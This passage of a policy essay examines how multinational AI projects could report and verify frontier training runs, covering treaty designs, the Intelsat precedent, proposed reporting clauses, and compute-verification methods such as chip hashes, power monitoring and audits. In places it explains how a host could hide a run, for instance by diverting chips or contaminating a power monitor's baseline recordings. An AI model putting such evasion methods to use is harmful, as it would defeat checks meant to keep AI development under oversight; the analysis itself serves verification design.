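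The draft treaty that accompanies the proposal lists nine kinds of major decision, including the choice of company, limits on the values that developers train into the model, its release date, the admission of members and changes to the treaty. Starting a training run is not on the list, so the United States could approve one with its own votes. The draft does not require the project to tell the other members that it had done so.

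MacAskill would put half of the project's computing in the United States. If the project had a million H100-equivalents, a training run on the American half could match Grok 4's training compute in 29 days, at 40 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision. Partners that met every quarter might not hear of the run until it had ended.

The voting rule for major decisions also protects partners less than it first appears to. Companies could buy shares but could not vote. If they bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5 per cent, just over two-thirds. Under the main proposal, it still could not act alone, because six founders would have to agree. The draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes, so negotiators who copied it would have to specify how to count non-voting shares.

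MacAskill includes other protections against an American takeover of the project. The other half of the computing would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed, each founder would also hold an encrypted part of the finished model, and nobody could assemble the parts unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. The draft treaty leaves out the switches.

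A shut-off switch is of little use to a government that doesn't know what the chips are doing. It could only shut down a whole site on suspicion, which would do great harm to every member, so it would probably hesitate. If the host has to report how the chips are used, the switch gives members a strong way to insist that the reports be honest, because a host that refused to explain a block of missing chip-hours would risk losing the site.

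The partners might also get a reporting rule through the responsible scaling policy that Forethought's draft requires the project to follow. Such a policy sets safety conditions that developers must meet as models become more powerful. The project's policy would need two-thirds of the votes to pass, so the partners could ask for notice of each training run as one of its conditions.

Members would also accept limits on their own work. They could train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP only if the project approved the run and could check that it would not give the model a meaningful ability to automate AI research. The project could change the threshold as methods improved. This is the strongest reporting rule in the draft, because it applies before training and extends to sites the project does not own. But a run the size of Grok 4 stays below the threshold, so a member could complete one domestically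 without the project's approval. The main proposal is stricter and would have members stop all frontier training outside the project, but it does not define how large a frontier run is.

### The Oxford and allied designs

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose an AI project without the United States or China in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The project's members would be "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and computing power that are too small to stay at the frontier alone. The memo explains why these countries should pool their resources but leaves most of the rules to the founders. It sets no voting shares, no procedure for approving a training run and no duty to report one.

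The design that Abecassis and colleagues prefer would still affect what members know. They want a few core sites, fewer than the number of member states, so some members would host none. They want governments to oversee the project but appointed leaders to run it, because slow consensus has hampered earlier joint ventures. Leaders with that much freedom might start a training run and report it only at the next meeting. The design would also allow several levels of participation, from founders to research partners, and a research partner might see scientific results but not the chip calendar.

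The bridge powers might spread a run over computing centres in several countries. Each host would know when its own chips joined the run and how long they ran, even if the project reported nothing to it. No host would know the total compute until the hosts combined their figures. The project would therefore find it easier to hide a run's size from the hosts than its start.

Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading AI companies. He thinks the American government would be more likely to notify and consult its partners and then decide for itself than to let them vote. The clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard the buildings, vet the staff and protect the networks. Partners would mainly influence the project by raising objections or threatening to leave. Threatening to leave would give them some leverage because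 the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply essential parts of the chip industry.

| | MacAskill | Abecassis and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The US, eight allies and later buyers | Mid-sized economies, without the US or China | The US, its allies and companies |
| Who could start a run | The US, with its own votes | Not settled, perhaps appointed managers | The US, after consulting partners |
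| Where the chips would be | Half in the US, half in other founding states | A few core sites in member states | The US |
| Duty to report the project's runs | None in the draft | None | Expected, but no rule proposed |
| Members' own runs | Approval above 10²⁷ FLOP | No rule | No ban, but the project gets the best chips first |

None of the three designs includes the reporting rule that would make the case for shared projects convincing. Belfield assumes that members would learn of each run, but in his design one country would hold nearly all the evidence. The Oxford design has no dominant member that could hide a run from the others, but its managers might be late in telling all the members about a run.

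### Three kinds of concealment

How much internal reporting helps depends on who is hiding a training run and from whom. All the members may hide a run from outsiders, one member may use the project's data centres for a run it hides from its partners, or one member may secretly train a model in its own country.

Suppose all six governments in the earlier example agree to keep their run secret from a rival. Six governments would then hold reports on the run instead of one, and any of them might reveal its dates during a dispute or to calm a crisis. But all six could classify the reports as strictly as a national project would, much as Britain and Canada officially kept the Manhattan Project's secrets as partners in it. The rival therefore couldn't rely on one of them to disclose the dates.

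Belfield offers two reasons why a rival might worry less anyway. The American government would struggle to secretly persuade its allies and companies to support a surprise attack. And because the members would raise their investment in stages, none would be likely to be hiding a second project of similar size. Both reasons concern very large undertakings and have little bearing on a single run. A project that already had its chips could complete a Grok 4-sized run without new investment.

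The rival would learn more if the project had to pass on some of what its members already knew. Belfield suggests sending adversaries redacted versions of the risk assessments done before each run and the test results from after it. The project could remove everything about the model's design and leave the dates and compute. This would take a shared project little extra work, since its managers would already have prepared the figures for the members.

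Rivals such as China could also become members, since MacAskill's proposal would give a board seat to any country with more than 1 per cent of the investment. The existing members could refuse them, because exclusion is one of the listed major decisions. A project that included every leading AI state would have few important outsiders to hide from. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses such a global project as one way to relax a ban on frontier training, but warns that it might need unprecedented coordination between governments.

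Internal reporting helps most when a member hides a run inside the project's own data centres. The partners know how many chips the site has, so any chips the host diverts must be missing from another job. Suppose the host diverts 20,000 of the 100,000 chips in the example. The declared run then takes about 183 days instead of 146 and ends in early July. By then the hidden job has used about 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a quarter of Grok 4's total.

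The partners would notice a five-week delay, but the host could blame faulty equipment and they might accept that. If they assumed that all 100,000 chips were working on the declared run, they would calculate its utilisation as 32 per cent, which is within the normal range, instead of the planned 40. Progress reports that give only the percentage completed would therefore not expose the diversion. The partners would need an account of what each group of chips was doing, and a way to check it against the site's own records.

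A national project has no partner governments. Its own auditors might notice missing chip-hours, but the government could order them to stay silent. The host of a shared project would have to deceive other governments that had paid for the chips and wanted them back.

Reports from the project reveal little about a training run that a member conducts in parallel at home, because the member would use its own chips, staff and electricity, and nothing would appear in the shared accounts. Partners might notice indirect signs, such as the member recalling its best engineers or asking for less time on the shared cluster, but these have many innocent explanations.

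A shared project could make parallel runs easier. Members would take home the project's research findings. In Belfield's design, they might also buy the project's older chips once it had replaced them, and receive the finished model through licensed companies or agencies, which could train it further. A government that started from the shared model would need far less compute than one that started from nothing. Belfield wants licensed users monitored to prevent copying and dangerous further training. He separately proposes a registry of advanced chips, which could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Such a registry would do more to expose a parallel run than any report on the project's own training.

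### What Comsat had to tell its partners

Intelsat is useful evidence because one powerful member managed a strategic technology that all the members had paid for. The founding countries set it up in 1964 under interim agreements and chose Comsat to manage the satellite system. Comsat was a private American company that Congress had created two years earlier. It also represented the United States on the governing committee, with 61 per cent of the votes at the start, so its partners had to monitor a manager that could outvote all of them together.

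The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) required Comsat to submit annual programmes and budgets to the committee and recommend which type of satellite to build. Comsat had to keep the committee fully informed of its decisions on contracts above $125,000, and it needed the committee's approval for equipment and development contracts above $500,000. The committee also approved the launch programme, the rocket supplier and the launch contracts.

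Partners could ask for more than these regular reports. Comsat had to give any representative on the committee the information needed to do the job. Committee members could inspect the books and records of shared costs at all reasonable times, and technicians nominated by the partners could help assess designs. For a training run, these rights would cover the budget, chip purchases, approval of the run and the final accounts.

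Comsat held 61 per cent of the votes, but the fourteen most important kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and launches, needed its votes plus at least 12.5 percentage points from other members. If the committee had not agreed on certain urgent matters within 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) points out that this was exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it.

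Intelsat's founders put satellite launches on their list of important decisions, and a launch is the nearest equivalent to starting a training run. MacAskill borrowed much of his design from Intelsat but left starting a training run off his own list. Adding it would restore a protection that the United States accepted in 1964, when it was far enough ahead technologically to build the system alone.

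The agreement also had gaps that an AI treaty could easily repeat. Members with less than 1.5 per cent of the shares could get a committee seat only by combining with others. The rules on approving contracts did not cover contracts that Comsat had signed before the agreement opened for signature, and by then it had already ordered the first satellite. Contractors generally had to disclose to the committee the inventions and technical data from their work, except data about rockets and launches. Rockets that carry satellites can also carry warheads, so the exception covered the part of the work with the greatest military value.

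In practice, partners received less than they had hoped. *An Historical Analysis of the Relationship Between Comsat and Intelsat* (Shifflet, 1985) found that the United States was very strict about what technical information it released. Export rules on military technology prevented American contractors from sharing some of it, and the State Department's Munitions Control Board refused some requests. In 1965 several foreign members complained that the Americans were using military secrecy as an excuse to protect their monopoly. Shifflet also writes that the committee rarely overruled Comsat. Abbott Washburn, an American negotiator interviewed for COMSAT History, recalled that Intelsat was "very much a creature of the United States" in its first six years.

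These complaints were about know-how, not whether a launch had taken place or how much it had cost. Partners can apparently learn the schedule and budget of a shared project while the leading member keeps its methods to itself. That is fairly encouraging for anyone who wants to know only when a training run starts, how long it lasts and how much compute it uses. But Comsat had no obvious reason to hide a launch and could hardly have done so, whereas a host could start a training run in an existing building without anyone outside noticing. Intelsat's history shows that partners can win broad rights on paper, but not whether those rights would expose a manager determined to hide its work.

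Intelsat also offers a parallel to members' own training runs outside the project. Forethought notes that militaries built separate, classified satellite systems outside Intelsat. The partners had the right to inspect Comsat's books, but they could learn nothing about those systems that way. From the 1970s, Intelsat also faced competition from domestic and then regional networks, and the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 included a procedure for setting up separate systems. Partners in an AI project might face similar pressure to permit separate runs, and a treaty could allow such runs on condition that members declare them.

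### Summaries, host states and willing members

Members may receive only summaries. The fighter-jet programme that Belfield uses as a model divides its partners into three tiers, with access to technology depending on what they pay, and an AI project could tier its reports in the same way. A one-page summary could still give members the start date, expected end and compute while revealing almost nothing about how to build the model. The danger is that members are told only that work is on schedule.

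The host state's control of the site is harder to overcome. If American agencies guard the building and vet everyone who works there, partners see only what the host chooses to send them. The host could keep one log for itself and another for its partners. Spreading the computing over several countries reduces the danger, because each founder then hosts some sites and depends on others for the rest. Having engineers from other member states work inside the data centre would reduce it further, although the host could bar them from some rooms or refuse them clearance. If all of a shared project's chips were in one country and only that country's staff worked on site, the host could hide a run from its partners almost as well as it could in a national project.

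States willing to join may also have less to hide. If open governments join shared projects and secretive ones work alone, shared projects will look more transparent even if their rules achieve nothing. With no projects to compare, nobody can measure how large this effect would be. A state might instead divide its own activities. Intelsat is a possible precedent, with commercial satellites shared and military ones kept separate. A government could give a shared AI project the runs it doesn't mind others knowing about and keep the rest at home. The shared project would then be open and its reports honest, but rivals would be wrong to be reassured, because they wouldn't learn about the other runs from it.

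Rules on members' own computing are especially important because they apply to the runs a government chose to keep out of the project, and because they stay in force if a later government is more secretive than the one that joined.

### The minimum reporting clauses

A founding treaty would need at least the following clauses before anyone could expect the project to hide less than a national one.

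1. **Scope.** The treaty defines a run's start strictly, counting compute inherited from earlier models and treating large later stages as new runs. It also covers runs already planned or under way when it takes effect, so that no run escapes as Comsat's first satellite contract did.

2. **Notice and approval.** The managers tell every member the planned start, length, compute and site at least 60 days before a run. Starting a run becomes a major decision, which the largest member cannot make alone. If that member refuses to accept a vote, the treaty should at least forbid the managers to release chips for a run until the notice period is over.

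3. **Reports during the run.** Notices at the first training step, at set intervals of compute and at the end go directly to every member government, including those too small to have a seat on the board.

4. **A complete account of chip time.** Each site reports every month how it used all its chips, including those that served users, ran experiments or stood idle. A report that covered only declared runs would miss the 20,000 diverted chips in the example.

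5. **Questions and inspection.** Any member can ask for the records behind a report and inspect them on site. The host may withhold details of the model's design for security reasons, but never the start, length or compute of a run.

6. **Records outside the host's control.** The site automatically sends copies of its logs to at least two other members, whose engineers also work there permanently. The host then has to falsify the logs as the site creates them, in front of foreign colleagues, instead of rewriting them later.

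7. **Members' own computing.** Each member declares its large data centres at home and gives notice of any run there above 10²⁶ FLOP, a tenth of MacAskill's threshold. Intelsat's members could leave three months after giving notice, so the treaty should also require a departing member to keep reporting any run it has already begun.

8. **Disclosure to non-members.** The project sends the start, expected length and compute of each run to an international body or to named rival states, on a fixed date that the members can't postpone by a vote. If the managers miss that date, any member may release the figures itself.

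## Checking what a project reports

Suppose the owner of the reference cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents declares a training run that began on 1 January, will last 146 days and will use 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Any of these figures could be false. Training may have started in November under another name, some chips may be used for a second model, or training may continue after the declared end. To test the declaration, a verifier needs evidence that the owner cannot easily alter. That evidence can come from the chips, instruments attached to them or people who work at the site.

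### Matching chips to a training record

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a DeepMind language model, sets out the design that much of the later research builds on. Each training step changes the model's parameters, and the data, settings and starting values almost entirely determine the new values. A copy of the parameters can therefore identify a particular point in a particular run.

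Firmware, the basic software that controls a chip, would make these copies. At random moments it would briefly halt the chip, copy the part of the model in its memory and compute a hash, a short code that changes if any number in the copy changes. The developer would keep the copy, and the hash would stay in protected storage on the chip or go to a server that the verifier trusts. If the timing were predictable, the owner could load a harmless model just before each copy.

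The developer would also keep a training transcript, which contains the data, the settings and the parameters saved along the way. Inspectors would pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the developer would have to provide the matching transcript. Secured computers would then repeat short stretches of the run to check whether the transcript leads to the parameters the chip recorded, without revealing the developer's data to the inspectors. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, but repeating a random 0.1 per cent of it would take about 15 days on 1,000 H100-equivalents. The results would match only approximately, because training is not perfectly reproducible.

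A verifier can also use the transcript to check the declared start date. The transcript should lead back to random initial parameters, so a developer that secretly began in November would have to explain why the parameters were already trained on 1 January. The copies would date the transcript if the chip or the server records the time of each one. In Shavit's example, each chip makes a copy about once every ten days, so 100,000 chips would produce one about every nine seconds. If the hashes went straight to the verifier's server, the verifier could date the first step to within minutes. If inspectors read only 11 chips, the earliest copy they found would come, on average, about a day after the start, and they could estimate the start from that copy's place in the transcript.

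Eleven chips a month would also be enough to expose a large diversion. In simplified form, Shavit's formula for the sample is

**number of chips = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)**

where p is the probability of detection the inspectors want and q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence. Suppose the owner has diverted 20,000 of the 100,000 chips to a hidden run. A chip has a 95 per cent chance of making at least one copy in 30 days, so q is 0.2 × 0.95, or 0.19. For a 90 per cent chance of detection, the formula gives 11.

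Shavit also estimated that catching any run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end, with 90 per cent probability, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Shavit assumed a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, which is more computing power than Epoch AI has counted worldwide so far. Five inspectors could do the work if they only had to catch runs at least as large as Grok 4's.

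Discovering a run 30 days after it ends is too late to give warning, so Shavit suggests setting the threshold at a fraction of the forbidden size and sampling continuously. Two other problems are harder to solve. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, and Shavit knew of no simple way to tell these from training, so some chips would have to be exempt. No chipmaker appears to have adopted the logging firmware, so the scheme doesn't cover the millions of chips already sold.

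### What researchers have tested since

A later paper, *PoTS* (2025), makes the training record easier to check. It describes a way to check single steps during a run, without waiting for the full transcript. The method is meant to catch a trainer who plants a hidden flaw in a model, but it would also suit a verifier who wants an answer before the run ends.

Zero-knowledge proofs would let a developer prove a statement about its training without revealing the data or the parameters. Early practical versions worked mainly on very simple models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a version for large language models, but it proves properties of a saved model. The proof is the same size no matter how many steps the training took, so it would do little to confirm a run's start or length.

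Electrical measurements look more useful for dating a run. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip as it ran 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their software distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were new to it. When they disguised training as inference in four ways, a detector given no examples of the disguise being tested still caught at least 99 per cent of training for three of the four.

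Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current supplied to an H200 during permitted work only, such as answering requests or sitting idle, and set a monitor to raise an alarm when the current differed from those recordings. In a day of tests, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds from the first training step. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100 monitored chips would produce about 270 false alarms a day, though a real training run would trigger alarms on many chips at once.

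The monitor's accuracy depends on the recording of permitted work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Verifiers would therefore have to control the recording session closely. The experiment also used one chip and a small model, and the only declared work was inference and idle time. Monitoring is harder at a site that has declared a training run, because the verifier has to tell one run from another.

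Evidence for whole sites is still theoretical. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a detector that uses a meter outside the computers, but tests it on simulated power readings. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much computation could be hidden, given a power record. That limit would help check a declared total but would not show when a run began.

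A verifier could also monitor the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would compute a timed hash of everything passing through them. An auditor could later demand the data behind any hash. With 3,200 random demands, the auditor would have a 96 per cent chance of catching an owner who had misreported one record in a thousand. The device was still a design in June 2026, though the researchers think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out of the building, but it would not reveal the training, because the chips exchange their results over cables inside.

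### Three tasks and six layers

Most of these methods test only part of a declaration. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at the RAND Corporation, describes three checks that a verifier has to make. The verifier must confirm that the declared uses of computing are genuine and follow the rules, that the declared sites have done no other substantial computing, and that no large undeclared sites exist. A state that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check, so the whole system is roughly as reliable as that check.

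The second task is compute accounting, in which the verifier adds up all the chip-hours at a declared site and looks for a declared use for each. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for declared work that runs unnecessarily slowly, chips that use more power than the work needs, and physical signals that don't fit the description. The first sign could expose the host in the earlier example, where diverting 20,000 chips lowered the declared run's apparent utilisation from 40 to 32 per cent. If the partners re-ran some of the declared steps on similar chips and reached 40 per cent, the host would have to explain the difference. Predicting how fast a given job should run on a given cluster is still an open research problem.

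An owner might also divide a forbidden run into jobs that each stay below the reporting threshold. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist propose a way for cloud companies to detect this tactic. This method may not work for a national project, because the state may own the cloud company.

Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, which they call layers. Each could in principle cover all three tasks on its own, so a verifier that uses several has some protection if one fails. The layers differ in how well they would establish the facts of a run.

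| Layer | Start of the run | Total compute | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Yes, from timed logs | Yes | Some features exist, but probably too easy to defeat |
| Network taps | Yes, if they are inside the cluster | Yes, by checking the logged work | Devices and analysis need development |
| Analogue sensors, such as power meters | Possibly, from sensors on individual chips | Yes, within a margin of error | Tests on single chips only |
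| Whistleblowers | If they know the date | Roughly | Ready, but effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews with staff | If they know the date | Roughly | Ready, but effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Occasionally | Roughly, from the site's capacity | In use, but effectiveness unclear |

The columns on start and compute are inferences from how each layer works. A site-wide power meter is the clearest example of a tool that measures only a total.

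Chips with built-in security features would give the most complete evidence, but they are the hardest to trust. A state has unlimited physical access to its own chips, and lone researchers on small budgets have broken the security of leading companies' products. Designers often cannot fix a hardware flaw after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. Engineers could avoid that expense by adding taps and sensors to existing sites, but the owner would worry that a foreign device might also steal secrets or sabotage the cluster. Both sides would have to examine the designs, take random samples apart and limit what information each device could send.

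### How long it would take

In July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues, a large group convened by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, estimated how soon states could verify different kinds of agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance* concluded that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after "a few years" of intense work (five in the summary table). The group deliberately chose assumptions that make verification harder, such as that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss.

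The five years estimated in that report would end in mid-2030, but only if governments had started a serious programme at once. The estimate covers installing special hardware in data centres and building a jointly verified facility for confidential tests. The UN Scientific Advisory Board sounds more optimistic. It lists the amount and allocation of computing among the things that states can verify "today or in the near future", though that phrase leaves the date open. David (in Somerville), a blogger who disclaims expertise, judged in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey published on 1 December 2026, that the technical tools were still not ready. On this view, a treaty that paused training today would probably have to close data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites.

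Agreements to pool resources are an exception. Harack and colleagues think states can already verify these, because joint institutions normally give their members enough information to show that nobody is misusing the shared resources. Members of a multinational AI project could therefore start checking how it uses the shared chips without waiting for new hardware. The conclusion doesn't cover rivals outside the project or what members do with chips they haven't shared.

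### Verified compute allocation disclosures

AI companies could begin a simpler form of compute accounting with their internal records. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposed in November that companies regularly report how they divide their computing between research, serving customers and other uses, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which wants companies to slow the development of more capable models. A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) presented a detailed version of the proposal.

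Each company would log every job on its chips. Each entry would list the type of chip, the chip-hours, the period and the person or account responsible. For research, including training, it would also list the code, the datasets and any jobs or AI agents that the work had started. For inference, it would list the model and the amount of text. Staff and AI systems would then sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable. They would also convert different chips to a common unit and estimate how many chips stood idle.

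The company would publish the result, perhaps every two weeks. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, 64 per cent of computing goes to research that improves capabilities, 19 per cent goes to customers, and 7 per cent is idle. The report would also describe a random sample of about 30 projects the company had classed as not improving capabilities, so readers could judge whether the labels were fair.

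An auditor has to check that the computing it can see matches the published division, and that the company has no other computing. Lifland argues that both checks are necessary even for a rule that only requires approval before a training run, because a company could otherwise train on chips nobody was monitoring.

For a rival government, the auditor's access is much more useful than the published report. The log records when each job ran, so an auditor who trusts it can tell when a run started and ended. The public would see only percentages, with training and experiments combined in one category. If a company moved its chips from experiments to a large run on 1 January, that category's percentage might not change.

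Dean and Larsen think their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat. They estimate that with additional safeguards, auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under strong pressure. Nobody has yet tried this system, and Dean and Larsen say they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail. The estimate is still useful for working out what an audit of that quality could miss.

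The reference cluster can do about 10²⁶ FLOP in a 30-day month, so 6 per cent of its chip-hours is about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On a cluster ten times larger, 6 per cent is about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table assumes 40 per cent utilisation, 16-bit precision, and an owner who could direct the entire error to one hidden run.

| Site | 6 per cent of its chips | FLOP a month | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
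| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 6,000 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 6.7 years |
| 1,000,000 H100-equivalents | 60,000 | 6 × 10²⁵ | 8 months |
| Colossus 2 | 88,500 | 9 × 10²⁵ | 5 to 6 months |

On a mid-sized cluster, a 6 per cent error could hide too little compute for a frontier run, but enough to exceed a treaty threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in five days. At Colossus 2, the same percentage is nearly as much compute as the whole reference cluster has. An agreement should therefore limit the error as an amount of compute, not as a percentage. To keep the unexplained total below 10²⁵ FLOP a month on a million-chip cluster, auditors would have to account for 99 per cent of its chip-hours.

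Dean and Larsen designed the system for companies. They suggest that companies report first through California's SB 53 and later through a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures, to give executives a reason to make sure their figures are true. A government that runs its own project doesn't face that liability. It could also appoint an auditor it controls, so other states would have reason to believe the audit's result only if they or an international body chose the auditor.

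### Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers

States could use human sources immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as "currently deployable", but adds that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. During a visit, an inspector could count the chips and copy the logs, but would need other evidence to show that the logs were complete.

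Resident inspectors would reduce that problem. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways of checking a ban on certain AI research, many of which would also help to check a declared run. One is to station auditors permanently inside the most important organisations, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. A resident auditor would notice when engineers took thousands of chips away from other work and could ask why on the same day. However, the American regulators did not need a foreign government's consent, and a state might fear that a resident auditor was a spy.

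Interviews can show whether the records agree with what people remember. The Chemical Weapons Convention explicitly gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a site. For an AI run, the best people to interview would be those who schedule the chips, replace failed parts and prepare the training data, since each learns the dates through different work. If a technician remembers a busy November but the log shows the cluster was idle, the inspectors know to examine November's power readings. Scher suggests that the researcher's home country might oversee the interview to prevent abuse, but an official in the room could discourage honest answers.

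Whistleblowers may come forward even when nobody knows whom to interview. Scher's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty body might not collect penalties, in which case it would need its own fund for rewards. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Someone who exposes a government's secret project may have to leave the country, and few people would leave without their children.

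Baker and colleagues warn that whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, so it is better at exposing an undeclared building project than a false start date. Scher proposes a cheaper alternative, in which at least five employees from different divisions sign statements. This would give each of them a personal reason not to lie, but a capable state could order them to sign.

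Inspectors also need a way to follow up a suspicion. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets them visit any site in a member state at short notice, and the state has no right to refuse. No member has ever requested such a visit, and requesting one amounts to a public accusation. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an overview of a possible verification system, recommends that the parties agree beforehand how to investigate a mismatch, with each step revealing more until they can tell whether a technical error or cheating caused it. It cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence. Baker and colleagues would first request clarification, then move to focused investigations, stricter monitoring and temporary pauses of whole clusters.

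### Asking one government or several

In a national project, the verifier can catch careless falsification by comparing the computing logs with electricity bills, repair records and staff accounts, which come from different offices. But one government can order all the offices to give consistent false information, and it has months to alter their files before an inspector arrives. The verifier needs timed hashes, sensors or resident inspectors mainly because it has no other source that the government does not control.

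In the earlier example of a shared project with six member governments, the verifier could ask each government for its copy of the chip calendar, the board paper, the progress reports and the accounts. To make a run that started in November appear to have started in January, the host would have to alter the calendar that the other five used to plan their own research. A partner whose scientists had asked for chips in November might also still have a record of being refused.

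Six matching copies of a log can all be false, because the host may have falsified the log before sending it to its partners, who would not know it was false. The verifier should therefore give most weight to what the partners learned for themselves, such as from their own researchers' use of the cluster, payments they approved and reports from their engineers on the site.

The partners might also agree to lie. If each of the host's five partners had an independent one-in-five chance of exposing a false date, the chance that at least one would do so would be 67 per cent. But allies that agree to deceive do not act independently, so the real figure could be far lower. A verifier from a rival state would do best to question the partners separately and without notice.

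The host of a shared project would also find it harder to refuse an inspector who wants only the dates and the compute, because it already shows its logs to five governments. A national project can refuse on the ground that no foreigner may see its records.

### What an audit of declared sites misses

Even perfect records from every declared site would not cover chips the state kept elsewhere. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying research limits, and expects it to grow as AI systems do more of the research and a hidden project needs fewer people. The records would also miss parallel runs that members of a multinational project may carry out at home, and runs on chips that developers rent in a country outside the agreement. An audit may also miss a run that ended before record-keeping began.

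Baker and colleagues note that small gaps can add up. Suppose a state hid 6,000 chips within the auditors' margin of error at a declared cluster and kept another 10,000 at an undeclared site too small for satellites to find reliably. If it could combine the two groups without loss, the 16,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about six months, though neither group would look alarming to the people checking it.

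Audits can sometimes catch a hidden run afterwards, when the state starts to use the model. Serving a model to many users takes a lot of chips, so the state might run it at a declared site. Shavit observes that chips could copy a model's parameters during inference as well as training. The owner would then have to produce a training transcript for a model that no declared run had created. An intelligence agency that needed the model for only a few hundred analysts could avoid this by running it on its own small cluster.

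## Weighing disclosure against theft, sabotage and racing

When a government declares its training runs, spies may find its work easier to steal and a rival may attack the project. Competitors who learn how close they are may also cut corners to get ahead. How serious these dangers are depends on what the declaration contains and what inspectors must see to check it.

### Theft

In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job in Amsterdam at an engineering firm that worked for Urenco. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had jointly set up Urenco to enrich uranium with centrifuges, which can also produce material for bombs. In 1974 Khan spent about two weeks at its plant in Almelo, translating German centrifuge documents into Dutch. At the end of 1975 he left with designs and lists of suppliers for Pakistan, where he went on to lead the enrichment programme. His network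 later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The first machines at Iran's Natanz plant were based on a design he had taken.

A shared project has more contractors and staff than a national one, and Khan needed access through only one contractor. But he stole drawings and suppliers' names. If Urenco had told Pakistan only when its plant would open and how much uranium it could enrich, Pakistan would have learned almost nothing about how to build a centrifuge.

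The AI equivalent of centrifuge drawings is the set of methods that make models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines how developers could protect them. A finished model's parameters can stay on a few guarded servers, but methods are also in code, documents and people's heads, and some are simple enough to pass on in a conversation. The study lists 44 ways an adversary might obtain them. Experts consulted for the study rated human spying and careless staff as serious risks even when the adversary is weak.

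Methods are also very valuable. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief who obtained a year's worth of progress would therefore get nearly three times as much from the same chips. For the owner of the reference cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, that would be equivalent to adding almost 200,000 more, which would cost about $8 billion.

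A declaration of a run's start, length and compute needs only three figures, such as 1 January, 146 days and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Dividing the compute by the length gives the cluster's average speed, which a rival could already estimate roughly from the cluster's cooling equipment. The total compute does not reveal the model's size, since a model with one trillion parameters and 83 trillion training tokens uses about the same compute as one with two trillion parameters and 42 trillion tokens. The total also does not reveal how the developer chose the data or designed the reinforcement learning.

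The compute total can give rivals one useful hint. If a state used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model as good as those that took ten times as much, rivals who knew both the total and the model's performance would know that a better method existed and was worth looking for. They would still have to find the method, and they could not make the comparison until they had tested the model or stolen the test results.

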